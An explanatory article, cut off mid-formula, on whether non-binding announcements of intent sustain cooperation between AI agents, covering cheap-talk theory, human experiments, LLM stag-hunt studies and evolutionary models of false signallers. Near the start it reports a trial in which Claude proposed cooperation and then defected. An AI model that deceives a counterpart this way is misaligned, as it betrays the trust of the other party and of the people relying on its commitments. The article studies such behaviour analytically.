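# Non-binding announcements of intent and cooperation between AI agents: what network structure and repeated interaction contribute

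## Agents that announce an intention before they act

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses what messages to send and what actions to take. Companies increasingly run agents that interact with other parties' agents, and these agents often tell each other what they plan to do before they act. Game theorists have studied such messages since the 1980s as "cheap talk", meaning communication that is non-binding and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff.

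Suppose two firms share a prepaid credit for an outside data service, and each firm's agent draws on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, gives a shared credit as its first example of a resource that agents can run down while each pursues its own task sensibly. Before starting work, each agent tells the other that it will use no more than half the credit. Neither can see how much the other then uses. An agent that takes more than its half finishes more of its owner's work. But if both take more, the credit runs out before either has finished its jobs, and both owners are worse off than if both agents had kept their word. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate.

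In one trial from *From Apology to Action* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another trial, Google's Gemini announced that it would cooperate in the next round, and both agents did.

Can these announcements sustain cooperation when each agent gains by breaking its word? If so, do they work alone, or only when agents have fixed neighbours or meet the same partners repeatedly? The second question is hard to answer because "network" has several meanings in this literature and because agents with fixed neighbours also meet the same partners repeatedly.

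### What makes the talk cheap

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication, and the survey *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the same three terms. Costless means that sending the message does not itself lower the sender's payoff, whether or not the sender intends to keep its word. Nonbinding means that the sender can still take any action it could have taken before. Nonverifiable means that no outside party can certify the message as true. An announcement of intent meets this last condition almost automatically, since the action it describes hasn't happened yet.

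"Announcement" here always means a message in which an agent states the action it intends to take. Much of the theory instead concerns speakers who reveal something they already know, as in Farrell and Rabin's running example of a job applicant who tells an employer how able she is. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) treats the signalling of intentions as a separate problem, and it is the one that matters for the two agents and their credit.

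Cheap talk can have large effects. Payoffs depend only on what the parties do, but a listener who believes a message may act differently, which changes everyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin think that people who dismiss cheap talk confuse having no direct effect on payoffs with having no effect at all.

Contracts, deposits and costly signals also tie what agents say to what they do, by changing the payoffs. Under a contract, a court or a platform penalises an agent that overdraws. With a deposit, the agent hands over a stake and forfeits it if it breaks its word, so it has no incentive to overdraw if the stake is larger than the gain. A costly signal is persuasive because sending it would not be worthwhile for a liar. The standard example, from the economist Michael Spence, is education. A degree can reveal ability if less able people would not be willing to do the work to earn one. Cheap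 talk does not change the payoffs. Song, Shen and Han (2025) point out in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* that conventional evolutionary models therefore predict it makes no difference, and that most theorists have studied binding communication instead.

Experiments with AI agents make announcements non-binding by design. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent publicly announces what it intends to do, then privately chooses its actual action. An agent that deviates from its announcement faces no penalty beyond the game's own payoffs.

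### A problem of temptation and a problem of trust

The donation game is the standard model of the temptation to defect. Each of two players can cooperate, giving up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b, or defect by doing nothing. If b = 6 and c = 1, two cooperators each gain 6 and give up 1, for a payoff of 5. If only one player cooperates, it gets −1 and its partner gets 6. If neither cooperates, both get 0. The table shows one player's payoffs in this game and in a second game, the stag hunt.

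| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Donation game (b = 6, c = 1) | Same game, rescaled | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 5 | R = 1 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | S = −0.2 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6 | T = 1.2 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | P = 0 | 3 |

The rescaled column divides every payoff by b − c, here 5, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1. The letters are conventional: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the sucker's payoff, T the temptation and P the punishment for mutual defection. Dividing every payoff by the same positive number preserves the ranking of the outcomes and replaces the two parameters b and c with one. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, call this parameter the dilemma strength and define it as r = c/(b − c). With the numbers above, r = 1/5 = 0.2.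 The sucker's payoff is then −c/(b − c) = −r, and the temptation is b/(b − c) = 1 + r.

Here r is what a player gains by defecting, as a share of what mutual cooperation is worth. The gain is the same whatever the partner does. When r = 0.2, for example, it is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 against a cooperator and 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2 against a defector. The ratio of the benefit of help to its cost is b/c = 1 + 1/r, which is 6 when r = 0.2 and 51 when r = 0.02. Cooperation is harder to sustain as r grows.

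The stag hunt comes from a remark of Rousseau's about hunters who can bring down a deer together or chase a hare alone. The payoffs in the table are from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a shared deer is worth 4 to each, and a hunter who hunts deer alone gets nothing. Cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, so a hunter who is sure the partner will hunt deer has no reason to chase a hare. Hunters may still fail to cooperate because they doubt each other. If a hunter thinks the partner will hunt deer with probability p, joining in is worth 4p on average, which beats 3 only when p is above three quarters.

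In the donation game, the same calculation favors defection however confident an agent is that its partner will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 1.2p − 0.2 and defecting is worth 1.2p, so defecting is worth 0.2 more at every value of p. An announcement that the partner fully believes could secure cooperation in a stag hunt, but it does not change the partner's incentive to defect in a single donation game between strangers.

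Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, contrasts the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma using an example from David Hume, two men in a rowboat. If the men sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, and they are in a stag hunt. If they sit one behind the other with a full set of oars each, and both are very tired and prefer to rest whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the family of games that includes the donation game.

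A shared resource can pose either problem, depending on how much more can be taken before it collapses. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fishing game in which five agents each take between 0 and 5 fish from a lake. If the total goes above 15, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. When the other four agents take 3 each, the fifth does best to take 3 as well, because a fourth fish would collapse the lake. When the others take only 2 each, the fifth does best to take 5, which the lake can sustain. Conflicts over a shared resource are therefore not always prisoner's dilemmas, although the prisoner's dilemma is the harder case and the one that most of the models address.

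### How strategies spread by copying

Because belief can't make cooperation the better choice in the donation game, the models explain cooperation by how strategies spread through a population. Evolutionary game theory doesn't assume that players reason their way to the best action. Each agent plays a fixed strategy and receives payoffs. From time to time, it compares itself with another agent and may switch to that agent's strategy, more likely so if the other's payoff is higher. Strategies with high payoffs therefore become common. Skyrms stresses that this process doesn't depend on genes, since cultural change or learning from others can follow the same rule. Among AI agents, the equivalent might be owners replacing a badly performing agent with a copy of a better one.

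Song and colleagues use a common form of the rule, the Fermi function. An agent copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))),

where β, the selection intensity, sets how closely agents attend to the difference. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 10, the value in their simulations of structured populations, an agent that finds another earning 0.2 more copies it about 88% of the time, and an agent that finds another earning 0.2 less still copies it about 12% of the time. At β = 0.1 the better-paid strategy has a 50.5% chance of being the one that spreads, which is barely selection at all.

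In these models, an agent occasionally ignores everyone else's payoffs and picks a strategy at random, which is called mutation or exploration. Without these random changes, a strategy that has died out can never return, and a small population may get stuck in a state it reached by chance. Song and colleagues set the probability of a random change at one in 100,000 updates.

The outcome of copying depends on who meets whom. In a well-mixed population, any member is equally likely to meet any other. If a share x of such a population cooperates in the donation game, a cooperator earns x − r(1 − x) on average and a defector earns (1 + r)x. The defector earns r more whatever x is, because defectors gain r more in each encounter and both types face the same mix of partners. Copying therefore leads to universal defection. In the stag hunt, by contrast, with the payoffs in the table, deer hunting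 spreads if more than three quarters of the population already hunt deer and dies out if fewer do.

Skyrms concludes from the argument about the prisoner's dilemma that any explanation of cooperation in a real prisoner's dilemma must show how cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance. This can happen in a structured population, where agents meet only their neighbours on a network. Neighbours copy one another's strategies, which produces patches of agents with the same strategy, and cooperators inside a patch mostly meet other cooperators. This effect is called network reciprocity. The usual example of such a network is a square lattice, a grid on which each agent has four neighbours.

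Announcements may also give agents a way to sort partners. An agent can help partners who announce cooperation and not those who stay silent. But a defector can announce cooperation too, so Song and colleagues give their populations four strategies that differ in what agents announce and how they respond.

### Who plays, who hears and who copies

The claim that announcements "need a network" is vague unless it specifies what the network's links represent. Links may show who plays with whom, which determines payoffs, or who copies whom, which determines where a successful strategy can spread. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) formally separates these into an interaction graph and a replacement graph over the same set of agents. Once agents can talk, links may also show who hears whom. An agent could read announcements from hundreds of others on a public board but only ever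 deal with three of them.

These relations can differ in range, which affects whether cooperation spreads. A plant, for example, competes with the plants next to it but may scatter its seeds widely. Skyrms reports work by Eshel, Sansone and Shaked on stag hunts between neighbours, in which a small clump of cooperators reliably grows and takes over only if agents can copy from sufficiently further away than they play. Defectors at the edge of the clump can then see how well the cooperators in its interior are doing. If agents instead play widely and copy narrowly, the same framework favours spite, meaning behaviour that hurts the agent itself but hurts others more.

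| Setting | Who plays with whom | Who hears whom | Who copies whom | Memory of past play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, well-mixed model | Anyone with anyone | Current partner | Anyone | None |
| Song and colleagues, lattice model | Four neighbours | The same four | The same four | None |
| Shi and colleagues, *When Agents Lie* | All five agents together | Everyone hears everyone | No copying | Trust scores carried over ten rounds |

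In the lattice model, a single set of links serves all three functions, so it is impossible to tell from a result of that model alone which function produced it.

### Fixed neighbours and remembered partners

The last column of the table distinguishes meeting the same partners repeatedly from responding to their past behaviour. Agents on a lattice face the same four neighbours in every round, but in the model of Song and colleagues they don't behave as if they were in a repeated game, because each strategy responds only to the partner's current announcement. An agent that cooperates with announcers will cooperate with a neighbour that announced and then defected in earlier rounds, as long as the neighbour announces again. The agent's low payoff may lead it to copy a different strategy, but that strategy will also ignore the neighbour's past defections.

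Repeated play can support cooperation between just two agents if each remembers what the other did and responds to it. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim 1. He supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another, so the expected length of the game is 2.5 rounds. Two players who cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good, can expect 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. A player who always defects against such a partner gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the expected 1.5 further rounds, for a total of 7. Its partner gets 4, and two constant defectors get 5 each. Cooperation is now the best reply to a cooperator who remembers, so Skyrms calls the repeated game a stag hunt. Cooperators still need to trust that their partners will cooperate too. If agents with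 these two strategies meet at random, the cooperators' share grows only if they already make up more than two thirds of the population.

In a repeated game, an agent gives up nothing by announcing an intention and no contract binds it to follow through, but if it doesn't, its partner can withhold cooperation afterwards. Experimenters who want to study announcements without this effect have to design their experiments to remove it. According to Crawford, the typical experiment has people play a game many times but pairs them randomly and anonymously each time, so that they gain experience of the game while repeated encounters with the same person are unlikely or impossible.

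## When a free announcement deserves to be believed

Suppose two agents that have never met play the donation game once, again with b = 6 and c = 1, and one of them announces that it will cooperate. There is a short argument that its partner should ignore the message:

1. Announcing costs nothing and leaves the payoffs as they were.
2. Each agent cares only about its own payoff.
3. Defecting pays more than cooperating whatever the partner does.
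4. So the speaker will defect, whatever it has announced.
5. A few agents might cooperate anyway, perhaps because their owners built them to. But every speaker gains 6 if its partner cooperates, so if an announcement has any chance of persuading the partner, defectors will make it too.
6. A message that everyone sends tells the listener nothing about who sent it.

How much a listener should learn from an announcement of cooperation depends on how often defectors make it too. Suppose 30% of speakers plan to cooperate and all of them announce it. If every defector also announces cooperation, a listener who hears the announcement should still put the chance of cooperation at 30%. If only half of the defectors do, the chance rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%, and if none do, it rises to 100%.

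In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information. The listener ignores what the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to match its words to its plans, and because the words don't match the plans, the listener is right to ignore them. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Farrell and Rabin point out that a babbling equilibrium always exists, even when nobody has any reason to lie. If two colleagues want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the other can treat the name as noise without either of them being irrational.

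Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language. People start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a babbling equilibrium is a good prediction only when the speaker's incentives would make its words uninformative anyway.

Incentives can also leave a message partly informative. Farrell and Rabin illustrate a model by Crawford and Sobel (1982) with a job applicant who wants the employer to think her somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't do. She would inflate an exact claim about her ability, so it isn't credible, but a rough claim can be credible if the next category up would overstate her ability by more than she wants. The more she wants to exaggerate, the rougher the categories must be. The donation game has no such limit on exaggeration, because even a speaker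 that is certain to defect wants its partner to be certain that the speaker will cooperate.

### Two tests of credibility

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for an announcement of intent. An announcement is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out when she expects the listener to believe it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They consider a message that passes both tests highly credible. The colleague who names a restaurant passes both because she wants to go where she expects her friend to go, and she gains nothing by sending him somewhere else.

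The table shows the results of the tests for the donation game and two versions of the stag hunt, the one from Skyrms and one that Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann. It assumes that a listener who believes the announcement cooperates in return.

| Game | Speaker's payoff if believed: keeps its word / breaks it | Payoff of a speaker that defects: partner cooperates / partner defects | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
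|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (Skyrms) | 4 / 3 | 3 / 3 | Yes | A liar gains nothing |
| Stag hunt (Aumann) | 9 / 8 | 8 / 7 | Yes | No |
| Donation game (b = 6, c = 1) | 5 / 6 | 6 / 0 | No | No |

The donation game fails both tests. A speaker that has convinced its partner still earns 1 more by breaking its word, and a speaker that plans to defect can gain 6 by lying convincingly. The assumption about the listener is also too strong here, because a listener that believes the announcement still has an incentive to defect. Farrell and Rabin conclude that two self-interested players clearly can't escape a prisoner's dilemma by talking.

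In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who goes after hare gains nothing by falsely announcing that it will hunt stag, though it could. A hunter who wants the stag needs the other hunter to join, so it has a good reason to announce its plan.

### Aumann's objection

Aumann's version differs from the standard stag hunt only in that a hunter who chases small game gets 8 instead of 7 when the other hunts stag, because there is less competition. Both hunters still do best by hunting stag together, for 9 each. But a hunter who has already decided on small game now also benefits from convincing the other that it will hunt stag. Aumann (1990) argued that every hunter would therefore announce stag, so the announcement conveys no information and should not change what anyone does.

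With these payoffs, a hunter also needs to be more confident that the other will hunt stag. If p is the probability that the other does, hunting stag is better only when 9p is more than 8p + 7(1 − p), so p must be more than seven eighths, compared with three quarters in Skyrms's version.

Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, explains why the argument may not be decisive. Aumann asks what a speaker would like the listener to believe. But if a speaker expects the listener to believe it, then in this game it will tell the truth and hunt stag. Both lines of reasoning are consistent, and which one applies depends on what the players expect of each other.

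Farrell suggested in 1988 that it matters whether a hunter chooses its action or its message first. If it has already decided to hunt small game, lying can only help it. If it speaks before deciding, it can still hunt the stag, and expecting the other hunter to believe its message gives it a reason to do so. Charness also cites a model by Hurkens (1996) in which sending a message reduces the sender's payoff, even if only slightly. The model predicts that the players will coordinate on the stag if sending a false message causes even slight psychological discomfort.

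Charness tested these ideas with 252 people in Barcelona, who were paired anonymously and at random in each of ten rounds. One member of each pair, the sender, ticked a form reading "I intend to play" A or B, and then both chose. In the stag hunt, with payoffs that included Aumann's incentive to deceive, 95% of senders announced the cooperative action and 94% of those carried it out. Both players cooperated in 86% of pairs, compared with 13% to 21% without messages, depending on the exact payoffs. When senders had to fix their action before writing the message, behaviour was erratic and much closer to the results without communication, as one would expect from Farrell's argument.

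Other experiments give Aumann more support. Charness reports that Cooper and colleagues (1992) used a stag hunt in which the safe choice paid 800 regardless of what the partner did, so a liar gained nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the better outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message and 90% when both could. Clark and colleagues (1997) let both players send messages in a game where the safe choice paid 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 if not, so a liar could gain 200. Players announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When both had announced cooperation, half of their choices were cooperative, compared with 96% when Clark and colleagues reran the game from Cooper and colleagues.

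Charness's subjects may have done so much better than those of Clark and colleagues because they had less to gain from lying. A successful lie gained a player 10 points in Charness's game, where mutual cooperation earned 90, and 200 points in the Clark game, where it earned 1,000. The risk of cooperating alone doesn't explain the difference, because in both the Clark game and the riskiest of Charness's three versions, a player needs to be more than seven eighths sure that its partner will cooperate before doing so itself. The experiments also differed, however, in whether one player or both sent messages. If the gain from lying is the reason, Aumann was right that an incentive to deceive weakens an announcement, but wrong that any such incentive makes it worthless.

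Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same forms and the same random pairing. 79% of senders announced cooperation, but only about one in ten of those cooperated. The rate was about the same among the few senders who announced defection, so the message carried no information, as in a babbling equilibrium. About nine in ten receivers defected after reading an announcement of cooperation. Breaking one's word was worth only 30 to 60 pesetas, or roughly 20 to 40 US cents.

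### When breaking one's word has a cost

That result fits the argument against believing announcements almost perfectly. But the argument assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the game, and people often don't. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if it were a coordination game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. They also remark that people seem to lie less and question each other's statements less than game theory suggests they should.

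Suppose that breaking a promise feels as bad to a player as losing k points. After announcing cooperation in the donation game, this player gets 6 − k by defecting against a cooperator and −k by defecting against another defector. Cooperating gives it 5 and −1. If k is greater than the 1 point it gives up by helping, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the player doesn't need to trust its partner to keep its word. The listener still can't rely on the announcement alone, because players with a lower k will make it too. But if both players have to announce cooperation, each one's own promise may be enough to make it cooperate, even if neither knows the other's k.

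Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to break non-binding promises. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, review two main explanations. The first is that people feel guilty about letting down someone who they think expects them to keep their promise. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) found experimental evidence that promises raise these expectations and that this leads people to keep their word. Vanberg (2008) argued instead that people keep promises mainly because they have committed themselves, and less because of what the other person expects. The explanations lead to different predictions when the listener openly disbelieves the promise, because guilt about disappointing the listener should then disappear but commitment to one's own word should remain.

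Two meta-analyses, by Sally (1995) and Balliet (2010), support the general claim that communication raises cooperation in social dilemmas. According to Casal and colleagues, Balliet found that face-to-face communication was particularly effective. Besides stating an intention, people talking face to face can ask questions, argue, agree on what would be fair and judge each other's sincerity. An average that includes such conversations is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a single line of text, which was small in some conditions of Charness's prisoner's dilemma.

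Casal and colleagues tested promises closer to the announcements in this debate, in a single game with 3,003 US residents recruited online. Five players formed a chain. The first could take 10 points and end the game, or pass to the second, who could take 20 or pass, and so on up to 50 for the fifth. If a player took the points, the other four got 5 each. If everyone passed, each got 30. Players chose without knowing whether the game would reach them, and their choice counted only if it did.

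If all five players care only about points, nobody passes. The fifth player prefers 50 to 30. The fourth can foresee this and prefers taking 40 to being left with 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier player, so the first player takes 10.

In three of the four versions of the experiment, every player but the first could send a message to the player just before them in the chain. The message was either "I promise to Pass" or "I promise to Take", and it did not bind the sender. In one version players had to send one of the two. In another they could also stay silent, and in the third they could stay silent or pay 5 points to send a promise.

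| Version | Promised to pass | Passed, among those who promised to | Passed, all players | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 61% | 7.2% |
| Compulsory promise | 81% | 77.6% | 69% | 14.6% |
| Optional promise | 60% | 80.9% | 64% | 10.4% |
| Optional promise with a fee | 27% | 82.1% | 60% | 7.6% |

Only the compulsory promise raised cooperation by a statistically significant amount. Players kept their promises at about the same rate in all three versions, so the difference came from how many people made one. Charging a fee for a promise mainly led people to say nothing. It did not make promises noticeably more reliable, which one might have expected if the fee had screened out liars.

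The promises were informative. When a message was compulsory, 77.6% of those who promised to pass did pass, compared with 27.5% of those who promised to take. The promise did not cause all of this difference, since many of the people who promised to pass would have passed anyway. The rise in passing from 61% to 69% across all players is a better estimate of the effect of compulsory promises.

This game also mixes trust with temptation. Only the fourth and fifth players earn more by taking even when everyone else would pass. The second player gets 20 by taking and 30 if the whole chain passes, so passing is worthwhile if the chance that all three remaining players will pass is above 60%. For that player, a promise to pass is self-committing, as in a stag hunt. The overall rate of promise-keeping is therefore a weaker measure of resistance to temptation than it first appears. Still, passing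 fell sharply among players late in the chain when there were no messages, and generally stayed higher with compulsory promises, which suggests that the promises had some effect where temptation was strongest.

Casal and colleagues suggest that a compulsory promise works because it stops people from staying vague. A person who has just promised to pass may not want to see themselves as someone who breaks promises. People may also read the requirement as a sign that cooperation is proper behavior. Both explanations depend on the psychology of the person making the promise, so an agent without anything equivalent would be in the same position as a player with k = 0.

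### One word between language models

In the stag hunt, an announcement can help even if the agents have no such scruples. Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) tested this with groups of four language-model agents in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the hare hunters get 3 and the stag hunters get nothing. Before acting, each agent could broadcast one word, which the instructions described as non-binding cheap talk.

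The groups combined four models from different developers: Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Madmoun and Lahlou report that cooperation rose from 0% without one-word messages to 48.3% with them. In the 2025 preprint, they add that the agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well, probably because they did not name an action.

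A later paper, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), reports the same result as a rise from 0% to 96.7%. The lower figure, 48.3%, is half of that after rounding. The most likely explanation is that both figures come from the same data and the lower one divides by twice as many decisions. Each round with communication has two stages, a message and a hunt. If the calculation counted both stages as chances to cooperate but only the hunt could count as cooperation, the highest possible score would be 50%.

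A second setting in the preprint, in which Madmoun and Lahlou formed each group from two pairs of related models, supports the same conclusion. The main table gives these groups a cooperation rate of 50.0% with communication, but their average payoff was 30 points with no variation. The game lasted three rounds and awarded at most 10 points a round, so every agent must have hunted stag in every round. The appendix gives their cooperation rate as 100%, twice the figure in the main table. Doubling the mixed groups' 48.3% in the same way gives 96.7%, which is probably the correct figure.

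A little reassurance can switch all four agents from hare to stag, which makes a jump from 0% to nearly 100% less surprising. Hunting stag has a higher expected score than the certain 3 points for hare only if an agent thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will join in. If it judges each of them separately, it must be about 67% sure of each one, so four agents with moderate doubts will all hunt hare. The announcement is self-committing, and a hare hunter gains nothing by lying because hare yields 3 points whatever the others do, so Aumann's objection doesn't apply to this game.

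The experiment changed the prompt as well as the channel. Agents with messages were told to send a word that would help them coordinate with the others, while agents without messages were instead told to analyse the risk of coordination failure. Some of the improvement may come from this difference in wording. The same four agents also played all three rounds and could see what had happened before, so these were not single encounters.

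El Mir and colleagues later ran the game for five rounds with the same four models and one-word messages. All four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. Of all individual choices, 89% were for stag, with the rate falling from 98% in the first round to 85% in the last. Cooperation remained high with announcements, but was less complete than in the earlier experiment.

Madmoun and Lahlou also report a test with OpenAI models in which cooperation was 0% without messages and 100% with them, but the agents had no temptation to resist. In this game, each of four agents receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot and divide it equally, and agents can then pay to punish one another. The multiplier in this test was 4, so under the paper's payoff formula an agent gets back exactly one token for each token it contributes. In the paper's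 main experiments the multiplier was 1.6, so an agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test messages in the game with punishment at that lower multiplier.

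## Announcements in populations where anyone may meet anyone

In a single donation game between strangers, a listener learns nothing from an announcement of cooperation once defectors make it too. But in a population of silent defectors, the first few agents to announce cooperation can recognize each other by the announcement. If they help each other and defect against everyone else, they do better than the defectors around them, and other agents will copy them.

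### The secret handshake

Robson (1990) developed this idea in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* and named it the secret handshake. A mutant sends a signal that nobody else uses and that does not lower its payoff. If its opponent sends the signal too, the two can choose actions that give both a higher payoff. Otherwise, the mutant plays as the rest of the population does, so it loses nothing.

Robson's main example is a coordination game, and the stag hunt from Skyrms shows how it works. At first, everyone hunts hare and earns 3. Agents with the handshake also earn 3 by hunting hare with agents that lack it, but they earn 4 by hunting deer with each other, so they spread. An agent that gives the handshake but still hunts hare earns only 3. Once most of the population has the handshake, this agent earns less than the others, so deer hunting persists.

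The prisoner's dilemma starts the same way. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, agents with the handshake earn 0 against defectors and 1 with each other. But an agent that gives the handshake and then defects earns 1 + r against each honest signaller, where r is the dilemma strength. Others copy it until no honest signallers are left. Robson therefore concluded that a population can cooperate temporarily in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but not permanently.

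In Wiseman and Yilankaya's (2001) model, from *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, a second wave of mutants too imitates the handshake and brings down the agents who rely on it. But sending the signal lowers an agent's payoff, so once everyone is defecting, agents who stop sending it do better. The signal then falls out of use and can serve as a handshake again. Wiseman and Yilankaya show that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time even as mutations become vanishingly rare. Although the cycle is similar, this is not a result about cheap talk between strangers, because the game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma and sending the signal reduces payoffs.

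### Staying ahead of the imitators

If defectors ruin a handshake by imitating it, cooperators might do better with several. *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* (Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms, 2011) tested this in a finite population whose signals initially had no meaning. Agents evolved to respond differently to different signals. The more signals were available, the better cooperative strategies did, because cooperators could use the variety to avoid defectors.

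Tag models use an even simpler rule: an agent responds to whether its partner's marker matches its own. *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals* studies a version with cheap talk, where each player responds in the same way to all messages that differ from its own. Agents following such a rule don't need to know what a message means, but they still can't tell a cooperator from a defector with the same tag, so defectors can exploit cooperators by copying their tag.

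*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) models a well-mixed population of 1,800 agents with 100 different signals available. Each agent inherits a tendency to send some signals more often than others, and a rule for whether to cooperate or defect in response to each one. Pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once per generation, and agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring.

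Some cooperation survived, but agents defected more often than they cooperated. In the most common outcome, one player cooperated and the other exploited it. No signal stayed useful for long. When one attracted cooperation, it spread, exploiters took advantage of it, and the population moved on to another.

Agents probably cooperate with senders of new signals partly by accident. An agent's response to a signal that nobody sends has no effect on its payoff, so selection can't remove a willingness to cooperate with anyone who sends it. Abolhasani and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could not be sustained at all in a simplified model that left out the correlations associated with rare signals. Each signal in their study also reduced its sender's payoff, but by the same amount for exploiters and cooperators, so this didn't screen out liars.

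Song and colleagues model agents that can only announce cooperation or stay silent. Every defector therefore knows which message to imitate, and cooperators have no new message to switch to.

### Four strategies and their payoffs

In the model, two agents meet, each announces cooperation or stays silent, and then they play the donation game. There are four strategies:

- An **unconditional cooperator (UC)** announces cooperation and always cooperates.
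- A **conditional cooperator (CC)** announces cooperation and cooperates only with partners who also announce it.
- A **false signaller (CD)** announces cooperation and always defects.
- An **unconditional defector (UD)** stays silent and always defects.

CC corresponds to the secret handshake in Robson's argument, and CD to its imitator. UC matters a good deal but has no counterpart there.

Song and colleagues also deduct a reasoning cost γ, between 0 and 1, from the payoffs of CC and CD. They borrow the idea from dual-process psychology, which distinguishes quick, intuitive choices from slower deliberation. On their account, responding to a partner's message or planning to deceive takes thought, while UC and UD do the same thing every time. Nothing is deducted for the announcement itself, since UC makes one and keeps its full payoff.

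The table gives the payoff to the strategy in each row when it meets the strategy in each column.

| | UC | CC | CD | UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UC** | 1 | 1 | −r | −r |
| **CC** | 1 − γ | 1 − γ | −r − γ | −γ |
| **CD** | 1 + r − γ | 1 + r − γ | −γ | −γ |
| **UD** | 1 + r | 0 | 0 | 0 |

UD earns 1 + r from UC but nothing from CC, because CC doesn't help a silent partner. CD earns 1 + r from both, less its reasoning cost. Announcements therefore protect CC only from defectors who stay silent.

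### Who displaces whom

In a UD population where a share x has switched to CC, a conditional cooperator earns 1 when it meets another and 0 when it meets a defector. It loses γ in either case, so its average payoff is x − γ. UD earns 0, so CC does better once x exceeds γ.

The payoff changes slightly in a finite population because an agent can't meet itself. If m of M agents are CC, each of them has m − 1 potential partners of its own kind among the M − 1 others and earns (m − 1)/(M − 1) − γ. With M = 100 and γ = 0.1, this payoff is positive once m reaches 11.

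The dilemma strength r does not appear in this condition because CC never helps a silent defector, so it doesn't matter how much the defector would have gained. Between these two strategies, the donation game becomes a stag hunt, in which CC spreads once it is common enough. That threshold is low if responding to announcements reduces a player's payoff only slightly.

Once CC is common, two strategies can displace it:

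- **UC** gets the same cooperation from CC but doesn't pay γ, so it always earns γ more. As long as nobody is defecting, checking for announcements is a waste of effort.
- **CD** earns r more than CC in a large population, whatever their shares. Both pay γ, so the cost cancels out, and what is left is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between a cooperator and a defector who look the same.

Both routes lead back to defection. UC no longer has any protection, so UD can exploit it and earn r more. CD can also exploit UC, but its advantage is only r − γ, so it has none if γ is larger than r. Once CD has taken over, there is no one left to deceive. Lying then gains nothing and still costs γ, so UD replaces CD. The population is silent and defecting again, and a new group of conditional cooperators can restart the cycle.

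If γ = 0, two of these steps can happen only by chance, because UC has no advantage over CC and UD has none over CD.

### From payoffs to long-run shares

These comparisons show which way copying pushes a population, but a single mutant often dies out before its advantage has had time to matter. To work out what happens in the long run, Song and colleagues use a Moran process, a standard model of change in a population of fixed size M. It works as follows:

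1. Choose one agent at random to reconsider its strategy, and another at random for it to look at. The first copies the second with the probability that the Fermi function gives for their average payoffs.
2. Start with M − 1 agents that share a strategy and one mutant with a different strategy. Repeat the first step until the mutant's strategy has either died out or taken over. The chance that it takes over is its *fixation probability*.
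3. Assume that mutations are so rare that each contest finishes before the next mutant appears. The population then has a single strategy almost all the time, and occasionally jumps from one to another.
4. Each new mutant is equally likely to have any of the other three strategies. Together with the fixation probabilities, this determines how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run, which is called the *stationary distribution*.

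The fixation probability has a fairly simple formula. Let Δ₁ be the mutant's payoff minus the residents' payoff when there is one mutant, Δ₂ the difference when there are two, and so on. Write qₘ = exp(−βΔₘ), where β is the selection intensity. Then

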